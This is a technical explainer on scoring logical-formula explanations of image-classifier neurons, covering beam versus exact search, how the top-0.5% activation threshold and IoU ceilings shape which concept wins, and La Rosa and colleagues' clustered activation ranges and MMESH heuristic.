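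A large gain does not always mean that a unit has such a theme. The IoU of unit 16 grows by a factor of 3.6, slightly more than that of unit 106, but its formula joins ice rinks, basketball courts and gyms to windmills, fire escapes and subway corridors. Mu and Andreas describe the unit as responding to unrelated concepts, as they do for 31% of the 128 units they inspected by hand. The gain may be just as real in such units, because if a neuron responds to both windmills and basketball courts, a formula that lists both is more accurate than either word alone.

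The authors made some generous judgements when they counted the other 69% of units as meaningful combinations of concepts, especially for the 28 units whose concepts seemed to share only a visual theme. In the appendix, they describe unit 5, "slum OR toilet OR pantry", as a unit for debris, but class unit 35, "beach OR tent OR caravan", as responding to unrelated things. Readers could easily disagree about both. If all 28 units moved to the other group, 47% of units would count as meaningful combinations and 53% would not.

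Mu and Andreas also note that longer formulas distinguish between neurons. "Pool table" is the best single label for 15 neurons. Only 42% of the labels used at length one belong to a single neuron, compared with 97% of the formulas at length three. They take this as a sign of specialization, but there are billions of possible formulas of length three, so even adding arbitrary terms would make nearly every formula unique.

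Makinwa and colleagues attribute the higher IoU of longer formulas mainly to length itself. They generated formulas of one to ten concepts for the same layer and found that average detection accuracy generally fell as IoU rose. This result is not conclusive, because recall may have risen as detection accuracy fell, and in La Rosa and colleagues' averages, pixel-level precision and recall were both slightly higher at length three than at length one.

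The first two additions usually seem to describe more of the neuron's behaviour, but later ones often do not. For unit 30, excluding doors, curtains and armchairs raises the IoU by only 0.001, which is too little to conclude that the neuron has anything to do with armchairs. Counting the hits and false alarms that each concept contributes would show which parts of a formula matter, but a search through thousands of candidates will still turn up some matches by chance.

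### A search that cannot miss the best formula

All these scores come from beam search, which can discard the beginning of the best formula. It was unclear how often this happened until La Rosa and Gilpin developed an exact search (first published in November 2025, revised in May 2026). Their search rules out most formulas by arithmetic, without comparing any masks.

The method first sorts the annotated locations into unique locations, which have exactly one concept, and common locations, which have several. For example, a pixel labelled only "cat" is unique, while one labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" is common.

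At unique locations, we can calculate a connective's effect from counts alone. Two concepts never share a unique location, so OR adds their unique hits, AND leaves none, and AND NOT keeps only the first concept's. The same holds for false alarms. At common locations, counts give only a range, because they do not show whether the two concepts' hits are at the same pixels.

Suppose a neuron is active at 100 locations, 80 of them common. At those 80, concept A has 60 hits and concept B has 50. Together that is 110, so the two concepts must share at least 30 hits, and they cannot share more than 50. This gives the following limits:

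| Formula | Fewest common hits | Most common hits |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 60 | 80 |
| A AND B | 30 | 50 |
| A AND NOT B | 10 | 30 |

Suppose that "A OR B" also has 15 unique hits, 30 unique false alarms and between 40 and 70 common false alarms. Its IoU is at most (15 + 80)/(100 + 30 + 40) = 0.56 and at least (15 + 60)/(100 + 30 + 70) = 0.375. If the search has already found a formula that scores at least 0.6, "A OR B" cannot be the best formula.

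But the best formula could still begin with "A OR B", so the search calculates another upper limit, this time on the score of any formula that extends it. For OR, this limit assumes that the remaining concepts add as many hits in each image as any concepts in the vocabulary could, and as few false alarms as possible. The limit is deliberately set high. If formulas could have any length, it would approach 1 for all of them and rule out none, so the method depends on a small maximum length.

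The search takes candidates from a queue, starting with the highest upper limit. It first tightens a candidate's limits by using counts for each image instead of totals for the dataset. If the formula can still grow, the search extends it with every concept and connective and adds the results to the queue. Otherwise it computes the exact IoU from the masks. Whenever the best guaranteed score rises, the search deletes every candidate whose upper limit is below it. A deleted candidate could not have led to the best formula, because the upper limits never underestimate the score a candidate can reach.

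For ResNet-18 and the roughly 1,200 concepts in Broden, the search estimated limits for about 128 million candidates per unit and had to compute the exact IoU of only 47. This took 96 minutes per unit on one graphics processor, about the same as ordinary beam search (99 minutes). All 512 units would take 34 days without parallel computing. La Rosa and Gilpin also used part of their arithmetic to speed up beam search, which then found the same formulas in about two minutes per unit.

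### What beam search missed

They then compared the two searches on three classifiers, using formulas of up to three concepts, the usual top 0.5% cutoff and a beam of five. The mean IoUs in this table cover only the units for which the searches gave different formulas:

| Network | Beam search formula not optimal | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, exact search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
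| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The differences in score are small. In ResNet-18, a gain of 0.004 in 9% of units would raise the layer's mean IoU by less than 0.001, so this error has little effect on published averages.

The percentages include ties, because La Rosa and Gilpin count a formula as non-optimal if it joins the same concepts as the best formula in a different way, even when the two have equal IoU. Such ties make up 17% of the cases in ResNet-18, 2% in AlexNet and 27% in DenseNet-161. Without them, beam search returned a formula with a lower IoU than the best one in about 7%, 23% and 28% of units, respectively. In DenseNet-161, the affected units have an average IoU close to 0.04, the level below which Network Dissection would not count a neuron as a detector, so even the best formula may be a poor explanation of those units.

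The meaning of a formula can change much more than its score. These examples are from ResNet-18:

| Unit | Beam search | IoU | Exact search | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | balcony interior OR control tower OR dinette | 0.0875 | (table AND dining room) OR balcony interior | 0.1001 |
| 45 | (house AND NOT manufactured home) OR roof | 0.1632 | (house AND NOT outdoor garage) OR roof | 0.1633 |
| 56 | (table AND dining room) OR lamp | 0.0451 | (table OR chair) AND dining room | 0.0508 |
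| 87 | (alley OR corridor) AND NOT wall | 0.0791 | (floor AND corridor) OR alley | 0.0908 |

For unit 56, beam search returns a formula that describes lamps in any room, while the best formula describes the furniture of dining rooms. Most of the formulas that beam search missed in the three networks contain different concepts from the ones it chose, and they often use AND or AND NOT. For unit 30, beam search can build the best formula only if it keeps "table" or "dining room" after the first round and "table AND dining room" after the second. Either concept may not score well alone, because many tables are outside dining rooms and a dining room contains much besides tables.

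Unit 30 also appears in the appendix by Mu and Andreas, where beam search found the same three-concept formula with the same score to three decimal places. Their longest formula for it, from a search that could use ten concepts, scores 0.089. The three-concept formula from the better search scores higher, so at least for this neuron, improving the search raised the score more than allowing longer formulas did.

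A wider beam would probably have avoided some of the errors. For unit 39, the beam of five returned "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", while the exact search found "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool". Mu and Andreas had found the same formula as the exact search in 2020, using a beam of ten. This is only one case, but it suggests that a beam of ten has lower error rates than a beam of five.

Exact search finds the highest-scoring formula, but that means little when a formula with a different meaning scores almost as well. For unit 45, the two formulas' scores differ by 0.0001, so which kind of building the formula excludes is practically arbitrary.

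Ties raise the same difficulty. For one neuron, beam search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", and exact search gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The first formula suggests that the neuron responds to ball pits except in dining rooms, but no image in the dataset is labeled both "ball pit" and "dining room". The two formulas therefore have the same mask and the same IoU, and nothing in the data supports the exception.

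La Rosa and Gilpin use this example to show that beam search cannot undo an earlier choice and can end up with unverified claims. The second formula is less misleading, but that advantage cannot come from the score, and the exact search guarantees only the score. In their pseudocode, a formula replaces the current best only if its IoU is higher, so a tie goes to whichever formula the search evaluates first. The second formula also implies that the neuron would respond to a ball pit in a dining room, which the data cannot test but a photograph of one could.

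Beam search also misses some of the best formulas when the range of activations is wider than the top 0.5%. La Rosa and Gilpin repeated the comparison on 50 DenseNet-161 units with a wider range of high activations, and 33% of the beam search formulas were not optimal. A quarter of these had the right concepts but joined them in the wrong way, which gave a lower IoU. None of the DenseNet-161 errors at the 0.5% cutoff were of this kind. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that wider ranges make it harder for beam search to find the most precise formula. This is plausible, but the wrongly joined formulas came from only about four neurons.

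"Optimal" here means best among formulas that repeat no concept and grow from left to right. A neuron that responds to beds in bedrooms and tables in dining rooms would need "(bed AND bedroom) OR (table AND dining room)", which has four concepts and cannot be built this way. La Rosa and Gilpin expect that describing neurons with several such behaviours will require longer formulas with a freer structure, which will be harder to read.

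## How does the activation threshold decide which formula wins?

Moving the cutoff can change a neuron's winning formula, although nothing about the network has changed.

### The top-quantile rule

The usual rule sets a neuron's cutoff T so that P(activation > T) = 0.005, meaning only the highest 0.5% of its activations exceed T. In the classifier that Bau and colleagues studied in 2020, each neuron in the last convolutional layer produces a 14 × 14 grid of 196 activations per image. The top 0.5% is therefore about one position per image on average, though a neuron could have thirty in one image and none in the next twenty-nine.

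Each neuron needs its own T because neurons' activations have no common unit. If we multiplied one neuron's activations by ten and divided later layers' weights on that neuron by ten, the network's predictions would stay the same, but a fixed cutoff of 2.0 would select far more pixels. Under the quantile rule, T would also grow tenfold, so the mask would not change.

The top-0.5% rule gives every neuron a mask of about the same size, which makes IoUs easier to compare between neurons. But that size does not depend on how often the neuron responds to anything. For example, a neuron might be more active on every clock pixel than on any other pixel, in a dataset where clocks cover 0.05% of the pixels. Its mask contains all the clocks and nine times as many other pixels, so "clock" has an IoU of 0.1. A second neuron might do the same for the sky, which covers 10% of the pixels. Its mask contains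 only a twentieth of the sky, so "sky" has an IoU of 0.05. Both IoUs are low even though each neuron separates its concept perfectly from everything else.

The mask does not always cover exactly 0.5% of the pixels. In 2017, Bau and colleagues computed T from the coarse activation grid and then applied it to the enlarged grid, whereas Mu and Andreas enlarged the grid first. The order matters because interpolation turns an isolated peak into a slope. If one grid position has an activation of 3, its neighbours have 0, and T is 2, only about a quarter of that position's area exceeds T after interpolation.

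In 2026, La Rosa and Gilpin still described the top 0.5% as the common choice. Other options are a cutoff at zero, which Mu and Andreas used for a text model, and limits found by clustering the activations.

### What binarizing discards

Once the mask is made, the score doesn't depend on how far an activation is from the cutoff. In the ten-pixel example, where the cutoff was 2.0, the green water at 1.7 counted the same as the blue sky at 0.1, and the tree at 2.2 counted the same as the river at 3.4. A formula therefore gets no credit for being true where the neuron just misses the cutoff, and no extra credit for being true where the neuron responds most strongly.

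Two neurons can also have the same mask but behave quite differently below the threshold. One might be active on boats and almost inactive elsewhere, while the other is nearly as active on bridges as on boats. If only their activations on boats exceed the threshold, both neurons get the same formula and IoU.

Unit 150 of the scene classifier in Bau and colleagues' 2020 study has an IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes, using the top 1% of its activations, but it can distinguish photographs of airplanes from other photographs fairly well. Bau and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Instead of making a mask, they took the unit's highest activation in each image and used a single cutoff of 23.4 to separate the two airplane classes from the other 998. The balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on airplanes and the accuracy on everything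 else, was 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. This test is easier in one respect, because the unit only has to indicate that an airplane is present, not which pixels it covers. Still, someone who saw only the IoU would probably underestimate the unit.

### Where the 0.5% and the 0.04 come from

The 2017 paper on Network Dissection doesn't explain why it uses 0.5%, but a longer account of the method by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, does. They chose a tight threshold to reveal "fine-grained concept selectivity". They varied the share of activations above the threshold from 0.25% to 4% in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The method identified fewer objects when the share was below 0.5%, and gave more units general labels, such as colours and textures, when it was above 0.5%. In their examples,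 "brown" has the highest IoU under a loose threshold for both a unit sensitive to paintings and a unit sensitive to horses.

Zhou and colleagues chose 0.5% because it produces the kind of label they wanted. This is a reasonable aim, but it means the number of object detectors found at 0.5% partly reflects a threshold chosen for finding objects. When highlighting the image regions behind a single prediction, they instead used the top 0.2 of a unit's activations within that image.

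In 2020, Bau and colleagues used the top 1% and again left out units with an IoU below 0.04. They give no reason for either number in the main text. They also replaced human annotations with the output of a segmentation model, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate the effect of doubling the share.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the IoU cutoff of 0.04 as "surprisingly low" and unexplained. It adds that even the best example units in the 2017 paper reach only about 0.30. For most concepts, however, the highest possible score is far below 1, so these numbers are not as low as they look on a scale that runs to 1.

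### The highest IoU a concept can reach

Size alone kept "harbour" and "sail" from beating "boat", because the overlap of two masks is at most the smaller one and their union is at least the larger one. If p is the share of pixels where the neuron is active and q the share where the formula is true, the upper limit, or ceiling, is:

IoU ≤ smaller of p and q / larger of p and q

With p at 0.5%, a concept that covers 12.5% of the pixels can have an IoU of at most 0.5/12.5 = 0.04, the customary cutoff. A larger concept cannot reach this cutoff, even if it contains every active pixel. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels cannot reach it either, because the neuron's mask is more than 25 times its size.

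| Share of pixels where the neuron is active | Smallest concept that can reach 0.04 | Largest concept that can reach 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.01% | 6.25% |
| 0.5% | 0.02% | 12.5% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 25% |
| 4% | 0.16% | 100% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 100% |
| 50% | 2% | 100% |

The threshold therefore also determines which concept sizes can win. The first row may partly explain why Zhou and colleagues found fewer objects below 0.5%, since objects that cover between 6.25% and 12.5% of the pixels are excluded.

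Every pixel in Broden, for example, has one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers on average 1/11 of the pixels, or 9.1%. The IoU ceiling for a colour of that size is 0.055 when the neuron is active at 0.5% of the pixels and 0.44 when it is active at 4%. For an object that covers 0.5% of the pixels, the ceiling falls from 1 to 0.125. Zhou and colleagues conclude from their two examples that the painting unit and the horse unit are also sensitive to brown. That may be true, but "brown" could reach only a very low score at the tight threshold and a much higher one at the loose threshold, so the fact that it won is weak evidence on its own.

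The ceiling also helps answer the objection to 0.04. A score of 0.04 is 80% of the maximum for a concept that covers 10% of the pixels, but only 4% of the maximum for one that covers 0.5%. A neuron can reach 0.30 only with a concept that covers between 0.15% and 1.7% of the pixels, so the best examples in the 2017 paper are more impressive than they look. For comparison, the segmentation model that Bau and colleagues used in 2020 had a mean IoU of 0.234 on objects, even though it was trained to mark them.

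Both p and q are measured only on the images that enter the score. Network Dissection scores a texture only on images with texture labels, and a neuron may be active at 2% of the pixels there even if its overall share is 0.5%. The ceiling for a texture that covers 20% of the pixels in those images is then 0.1 rather than 0.025. AND and AND NOT shrink a formula's mask, so a very large concept can still appear in a winning formula at a tight threshold, as "bedroom" does in "bed AND bedroom".

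### The IoU expected by chance

Suppose the neuron's active pixels have nothing to do with the formula. A random pixel is then in both masks with probability p × q, and in at least one of them with probability p + q − p × q. The IoU we should expect, given enough pixels, is:

chance IoU = pq / (p + q − pq)

Chance IoU grows with the size of either mask but never exceeds the smaller of p and q, so at the usual threshold it is at most 0.005 for any concept. The cutoff of 0.04 that Bau and colleagues chose is at least eight times higher, which is a fair defence of it. This defence is weaker for very small concepts, because the search tries more than a thousand labels and a few of the small ones may match by luck.

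The defence of the 0.04 IoU cutoff fails when the activation threshold is lowered, because the neuron is then active at more pixels and overlaps more with unrelated concepts by chance. If the neuron is active at 5% of the pixels, an unrelated concept must cover 17% of them to reach an IoU of 0.04. If the neuron is active at 20%, a concept that covers 4.8% is enough. A study that lowers the threshold but keeps the 0.04 cutoff for detectors would count many unrelated concepts as successes.

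The next table gives the ceiling and the chance IoU for a small concept and a large one:

| Share of pixels where the neuron is active | Concept covers 0.5%: ceiling | Concept covers 0.5%: chance | Concept covers 20%: ceiling | Concept covers 20%: chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.000 | 0.003 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.500 | 0.003 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 0.100 | 0.005 | 0.250 | 0.042 |
| 20% | 0.025 | 0.005 | 1.000 | 0.111 |
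| 50% | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 0.167 |

In the 20% row, the large concept scores 0.111 even if it is unrelated to the neuron, while the small concept cannot score more than 0.025 even if the neuron is active on every pixel of it. The unrelated large concept starts to outscore the fully covered small one when the neuron's mask covers about 8% of the pixels.

Ecologists have the same problem when they ask whether two species tend to live in the same places. They call the same ratio the Jaccard index, and *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* proposes tests that compare it with the value expected for two independent species. Such a test would find significant overlap too easily if applied directly to pixels. Neighbouring pixels tend to share labels and have similar activations, so the hundred pixels of one horse are closer to one independent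 observation than to a hundred.

### One neuron, two cutoffs, two winners

To combine the two results, suppose a probing dataset has 100,000 pixels, of which 500 show lighthouses and 20,000 show sky. We score both labels for the same neuron, first with a cutoff that leaves 500 pixels active and then with one that leaves 20,000 active.

| Active pixels | Label | Hits | Union | IoU | Hits expected by chance | Hits compared with chance |
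|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | lighthouse | 200 | 800 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 80 times |
| 500 | sky | 250 | 20,250 | 0.012 | 100 | 2.5 times |
| 20,000 | lighthouse | 450 | 20,050 | 0.022 | 100 | 4.5 times |
| 20,000 | sky | 8,000 | 32,000 | 0.25 | 4,000 | 2 times |

"Lighthouse" wins by a factor of twenty at the tight cutoff, but "sky" wins by a factor of eleven at the loose one. The neuron is active at 450 of the 500 lighthouse pixels at the loose cutoff, so the precision of "lighthouse" rises from 0.4 to 0.9. Its IoU falls to 0.022 because 19,550 of the active pixels show something else, which is unavoidable for a label that covers only 500 pixels. That score is 90% of the highest IoU the label could reach at that cutoff.

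The switch to "sky" has some justification. At the loose cutoff, "sky" has 4,000 more hits than expected by chance, while "lighthouse" has only 350 more. "Sky" is the more useful answer for a user who wants to know where most of the activity lies, and "lighthouse" for one who wants to know which concept raises the neuron's activity most. IoU favours the first kind of answer when the mask is large.

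Dividing by the number of hits expected by chance doesn't remove the threshold's influence either. With 20,000 active pixels, no label can have more than five times the hits expected by chance, because even a neuron that is active at every pixel of a concept is active only five times as often there as on average. With 500 active pixels, the limit for "lighthouse" is 200 times. The drop from 80 times to 4.5 times therefore doesn't show that the neuron's weaker activity has little to do with lighthouses.

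We can check this by looking only at the 19,500 pixels between the two cutoffs. They include 250 lighthouse pixels and 7,750 sky pixels, compared with 97.5 and 3,900 expected by chance. Lighthouse pixels are therefore 2.6 times as common as chance would predict and sky pixels twice as common, so the neuron's weaker activity is still more strongly associated with lighthouses than with sky. But "sky" has the higher IoU in this range, at 0.24 compared with 0.013 for "lighthouse", so a researcher who read only the winning labels would conclude that the neuron responds to lighthouses at high activations and to sky at lower ones.

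### A loose threshold also rewards unrelated additions

The threshold also affects formulas with several concepts. Adding a concept with OR raises the score only if the neuron is active on more than IoU / (1 + IoU) of the new pixels. An unrelated concept rarely meets this condition at the usual threshold, but it may at a loose one, because the neuron is then active on a larger share of all pixels.

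Suppose the dataset also has 10,000 pixels of floor, none of them on a lighthouse, and the neuron is exactly as active on floors as on other pixels outside lighthouses. With 500 active pixels, changing the formula from "lighthouse" to "lighthouse OR floor" adds about 30 hits and 9,970 false alarms, and the IoU falls from 0.25 to 0.021. With 20,000 active pixels, the same change adds about 1,965 hits, and the IoU nearly quadruples, from 0.022 to 0.086, even though floor is irrelevant to the neuron.

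Adding an unrelated concept to "sky" would not raise its IoU, because the current IoU of 0.25 sets the minimum at 20% and the neuron is active at only 15% of the pixels outside the sky. But if "sky" had 6,000 hits instead of 8,000, its IoU would be 0.18 and the minimum 15%, while the neuron would be active at 17.5% of the remaining pixels. Adding almost any unrelated concept would then raise the IoU. Formulas for large masks are thus likely to contain concepts that only bring the formula closer to the mask's size, unless the first concept already fits the neuron well.

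### What happened when the threshold fell in real networks

La Rosa and colleagues tested how the threshold affects the explanations of 100 randomly chosen units. They started with the top 0.5% of activations and widened the range to the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%. They then did the same with the lowest activations, widening from the lowest 0.5% to the lowest 50%. The low ranges began at 0.000001, which excludes activations of exactly zero. For each range, they searched for compositional explanations and counted the labels in each category, such as colours, objects and scenes.

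As the range widened, colours became more common and objects less common. The mix of categories also differed between high and low ranges, even when both covered the same share of activations. La Rosa and colleagues explain both results with their paper's main hypothesis, that neurons recognize different concepts at different activation levels.

They considered the objection that colours gain only because a lower threshold produces a larger mask, and gave three arguments against it:

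- A lower threshold increases the overlap with small concepts as well as large ones. Since the IoU of small concepts should "converge to 1 faster", the mix of categories should stay about the same on average.
- Colours and objects have similar average segmentation areas, but they change in opposite directions.
- High and low ranges of equal size give different mixes of categories.

The first argument is wrong. As the threshold falls, a small concept's precision approaches 1 because the neuron's mask eventually covers the whole concept, but its IoU approaches q, the share of pixels that the concept covers. When the neuron is active everywhere, the overlap is the whole concept and the union is the whole dataset, so every concept's IoU equals its share of the pixels and the largest concept scores highest. In the lighthouse example, precision rose to 0.9 while IoU fell to 0.022.

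The second argument is convincing only if the areas are shares of the whole dataset, because p and q alone determine the ceiling and the chance IoU. An average segmentation area more naturally means the size of a concept in the images that contain it. In Broden, the source of La Rosa and colleagues' annotations, the average colour appears in 59,250 images and the average object in 491, according to Bau and colleagues. If a patch of colour and an object are equally large in a typical image, the colour therefore covers about 120 times as many pixels in the dataset.

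Broden has 584 object labels. If no pixel carries more than one of them, the average object covers less than 0.2% of the pixels, compared with 9.1% for the average colour. When the neuron is active at half of the pixels, the average object can reach an IoU of at most about 0.003, while three average colours joined by OR would reach 0.21 by chance. Some objects, such as walls and sky, are much larger than average and can still compete. But the two derivations imply that colours should gain and most objects should lose as the top range widens, even if the neuron's preferences are the same at every level. This part of the experiment therefore gives little support to the hypothesis.

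The third argument is much better because two masks of equal size have the same maximum and chance IoU for any given formula, so size cannot explain why they get different labels. If the comparison is sound, the high and low activations must occur on different things.

One reason for caution is that the ranges may not match in size. Many image networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so their neurons can have an activation of exactly zero at many positions. The low ranges leave these positions out. If the percentages for the high ranges include the zeros and those for the low ranges don't, the "lowest 20%" covers fewer pixels than the "top 20%", and size could again explain some of the difference. Reporting the number of pixels in each mask would show whether the sizes match.

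Two activation ranges can get different labels, as La Rosa and colleagues found, even if the neuron recognizes something in only one of them. For example, the highest activations might follow an object while the lowest are scattered over the images without any pattern. The search still returns a formula for the low range. With no real match to find, it returns the formula with the highest chance IoU, which for a given activation mask is the one that covers the most pixels. To check for this, a researcher could move each low-range mask to a different, randomly chosen image, keeping its size and shape, and repeat the search. If the same formulas win with similar scores, they do not depend on where the neuron was active.

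## How are formulas found and scored for separate activation ranges?

A cutoff at the top 0.5% treats the other 99.5% of a neuron's activations as inactive. Clustered Compositional Explanations, a method La Rosa and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead divides all non-zero activations into ranges and finds a separate formula for each.

### From activations to five formulas

The method has five steps:

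1. Run the probing dataset through the network and collect all of the neuron's activations that are not exactly zero.
2. Sort these activations into five clusters with k-means. This algorithm starts with five provisional centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its activations, and repeats until nothing changes.
3. Take the smallest and largest activation in each cluster as the limits of an activation range.
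4. Build an activation mask for each range, with a 1 at every pixel whose activation lies between the limits.
5. Search for the formula of up to three concepts that has the highest IoU with each mask.

Because each range has an upper limit, a pixel with a very high activation counts as inactive in a low range, just like a pixel with an activation of zero.

We can try this on the ten-pixel image, using three clusters instead of five. K-means tries to minimize the sum of squared distances between activations and their centres, and for these ten values two groupings tie for the lowest sum:

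| Grouping | Range | Pixels in the range | Best formula | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 to 1.1 | 1 to 5 | blue | 0.60 |
| First | 1.7 to 2.6 | 6, 7, 10 | water AND NOT blue | 0.67 |
| First | 3.1 to 3.4 | 8, 9 | river | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.1 to 1.1 | 1 to 5 | blue | 0.60 |
| Second | 1.7 to 2.2 | 6, 10 | water AND NOT blue | 0.33 |
| Second | 2.6 to 3.4 | 7, 8, 9 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0.75 |

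The groupings differ only in which range contains pixel 7, but this changes the formula for the highest range. An exact tie is unlikely with a whole dataset of activations, but the formulas still depend on the boundaries, and La Rosa and colleagues name this dependence as a limitation of their method.

The two older methods are special cases of this procedure. If there is only one range, from the top-0.5% cutoff to infinity, the procedure is Mu and Andreas's Compositional Explanations. If formulas are also limited to one concept, it is Network Dissection.

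### Why clusters, and how large they are

La Rosa and colleagues wanted each cluster to contain activations with a shared meaning. They did not divide the activations at fixed percentiles because they worried that this would split up activations that belong together. For example, if a neuron's activations on cars fell into two ranges, "car" would match only part of each mask and might not score highest in either. It might also score highest in both and keep another concept from being selected.

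K-means can't guarantee this because it uses only the activation values, not what the image shows. It puts each boundary halfway between two neighbouring centres, whether or not there is a gap in the values, so it can also split the activations on cars between ranges. K-means was chosen partly for practical reasons. La Rosa (2024) writes in his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, that more sophisticated algorithms needed too much time or memory for so many activations.

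K-means also produces clusters of very different sizes when the activations are skewed, with many small values and a few large ones. Because it minimizes squared distances, a few very large values can be worth a centre of their own, while a single centre near zero can serve a great many small ones. We can calculate the result for an exponential distribution, a standard example of a skewed one:

| Cluster | Range, in multiples of the mean | Share of activations |
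|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.60 | 45.1% |
| 2 | 0.60 to 1.35 | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.35 to 2.37 | 16.5% |
| 4 | 2.37 to 3.97 | 7.4% |
| 5 | above 3.97 | 1.9% |

The lowest cluster contains about 24 times as many activations as the highest. Real neurons may not follow this distribution, but any neuron with many small activations and a long upper tail will have the same kind of imbalance.

Equal quantiles would give all five masks the same size, so a given formula would have the same chance IoU in every range and the scores would be easier to compare. But the highest range would then contain a fifth of all non-zero activations. In the exponential example, it would start at only 1.6 times the mean, and the rare, very high activations would make up a small part of it. K-means puts those activations in a separate range, but its scores are hard to compare between ranges.

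### A faster search for each range

Plain beam search took more than an hour per neuron for a single range. At that rate, searching five ranges for each of the 512 neurons in ResNet-18's final layer would take more than 100 days on one graphics card. Computing exact IoUs takes most of that time.

La Rosa and colleagues reduce the number of exact computations with a heuristic called MMESH (Min-Max Extension per Sample Heuristic). For every image, it uses the size of each concept's mask and the number of hits, which the search already counts when it scores single concepts. It also uses two rectangles per concept, the smallest one that encloses the concept (its bounding box) and the largest one that fits inside it. From these it calculates the most hits a formula could have and the fewest pixels it could cover:

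| Formula | Most hits | Fewest pixels |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | hits of A plus hits of B, up to the number of active pixels | size of A plus size of B, minus the overlap of their bounding boxes |
| A AND B | the smaller of the two numbers of hits | the overlap of their inner rectangles |
| A AND NOT B | hits of A, up to the number of active pixels minus the hits of B | size of A, minus the overlap of the bounding boxes |

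The formula must cover at least as many pixels as it has hits, so the method raises the number in the last column if it is too low. An OR formula must also cover at least as many pixels as its larger concept.

Suppose a neuron is active at 100 pixels of an image. "Boat" covers 60 pixels and has 40 hits (pixels where the neuron is active), and "pier" covers 50 and has 30 hits. Their bounding boxes overlap in 10 pixels, so the concepts can overlap in at most 10. "Boat OR pier" then has at most 70 hits and covers at least 60 + 50 − 10 = 100 pixels. The union of the formula's pixels and the neuron's active pixels is at least 100 + 100 − 70 = 130, so the IoU is at most 70/130, or 0.54. Without the boxes, the two concepts might overlap much more, and we could only say that the formula covers at least 70 pixels, which would raise the limit to 70/100, or 0.70. If the search had already found a formula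 with an IoU of 0.6, only the limit calculated with the boxes could rule out "boat OR pier". The real method adds up hits and unions over all images before dividing.

The search computes exact IoUs in order of these limits and, like the exact search, drops every candidate whose limit is below the best score so far. The result is as good as plain beam search gives with the same beam, but MMESH cannot recover formulas the beam has excluded.

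La Rosa and colleagues tested the heuristic on 100 randomly chosen neurons with the usual top-0.5% mask. Plain beam search computed an average of 39,656 exact IoUs per neuron. Using only the sizes of the concepts reduced this to 23,602, and using the hits without the rectangles reduced it to 5,990. The full heuristic reduced it to 129, with a standard deviation of 712, so a few neurons must have needed far more than the average. The time per neuron fell to less than two minutes. If wider masks take no longer, all five ranges for the 512 neurons would take less than four days.

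The savings depend on the dataset. La Rosa and Gilpin later compared the two searches on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with only 25 concepts, none of which overlap. MMESH computed fewer exact IoUs (121 instead of 716) but took 10.4 seconds per neuron instead of 2.8, because calculating the limits took longer than the computations it avoided. MMESH also slows down as formulas get longer. On a dataset with 847 concepts, it took 0.6 minutes per neuron for formulas of up to three concepts and 27 minutes for formulas of up to twenty.

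La Rosa and Gilpin's exact search would remove the errors of beam search, but it is least practical for the ranges that most need checking. They report that it can become much slower when no formula clearly matches the activations, because it must then consider many candidates with similar scores.

### Scores from the lowest range to the highest

The main results are for ResNet-18 trained on scenes, with ADE20K as the probing dataset. Cluster 1 contains the lowest activations and cluster 5 the highest. All values are averages over neurons:

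| Activations | IoU | Precision | Recall | Sample coverage | Explanation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5%, single concept | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Top 0.5%, formula | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Cluster 1 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cluster 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Cluster 3 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Cluster 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
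| Cluster 5 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Mean of the five clusters | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

The clustered method's mean IoU of 0.15 is almost twice the 0.08 for formulas at the usual cutoff. But La Rosa and colleagues point out that clusters 1 and 2 raise the average. The other three clusters average 0.10, and cluster 5 has 0.09.

La Rosa and colleagues suggest weighting the clusters in future work, but weighting them by the number of activations would make the problem worse. With the shares from the exponential example, the mean IoU would rise from 0.15 to 0.19, because cluster 1 would count for almost half of the mean.

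The comparison between cluster 5 and the top 0.5% is fairer, since both cover high activations. Both have the same precision (0.18) and sample coverage, but recall is 0.22 for cluster 5 and 0.15 for the top 0.5%. La Rosa and colleagues infer that the wider range leads to formulas for slightly larger concepts that fit the neuron better. This seems reasonable, though the same precision is a little less impressive for a larger mask. If cluster 5 covers 1% of the pixels, its precision is 18 times the chance level, compared with 36 times for the top 0.5%.

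From cluster 5 to cluster 2, precision barely changes while recall more than doubles, so recall accounts for the rise in IoU. The formulas do not necessarily fit better, because high recall means little when a formula covers many more pixels than the neuron's mask, as with "harbour". Precision divided by recall equals the size of the neuron's mask divided by the size of the formula's mask, because the hits cancel out. Judging by the averages, the formulas cover about 2.7 times as many pixels as the neuron's mask in cluster 2, and about 1.2 times as many in cluster 5.

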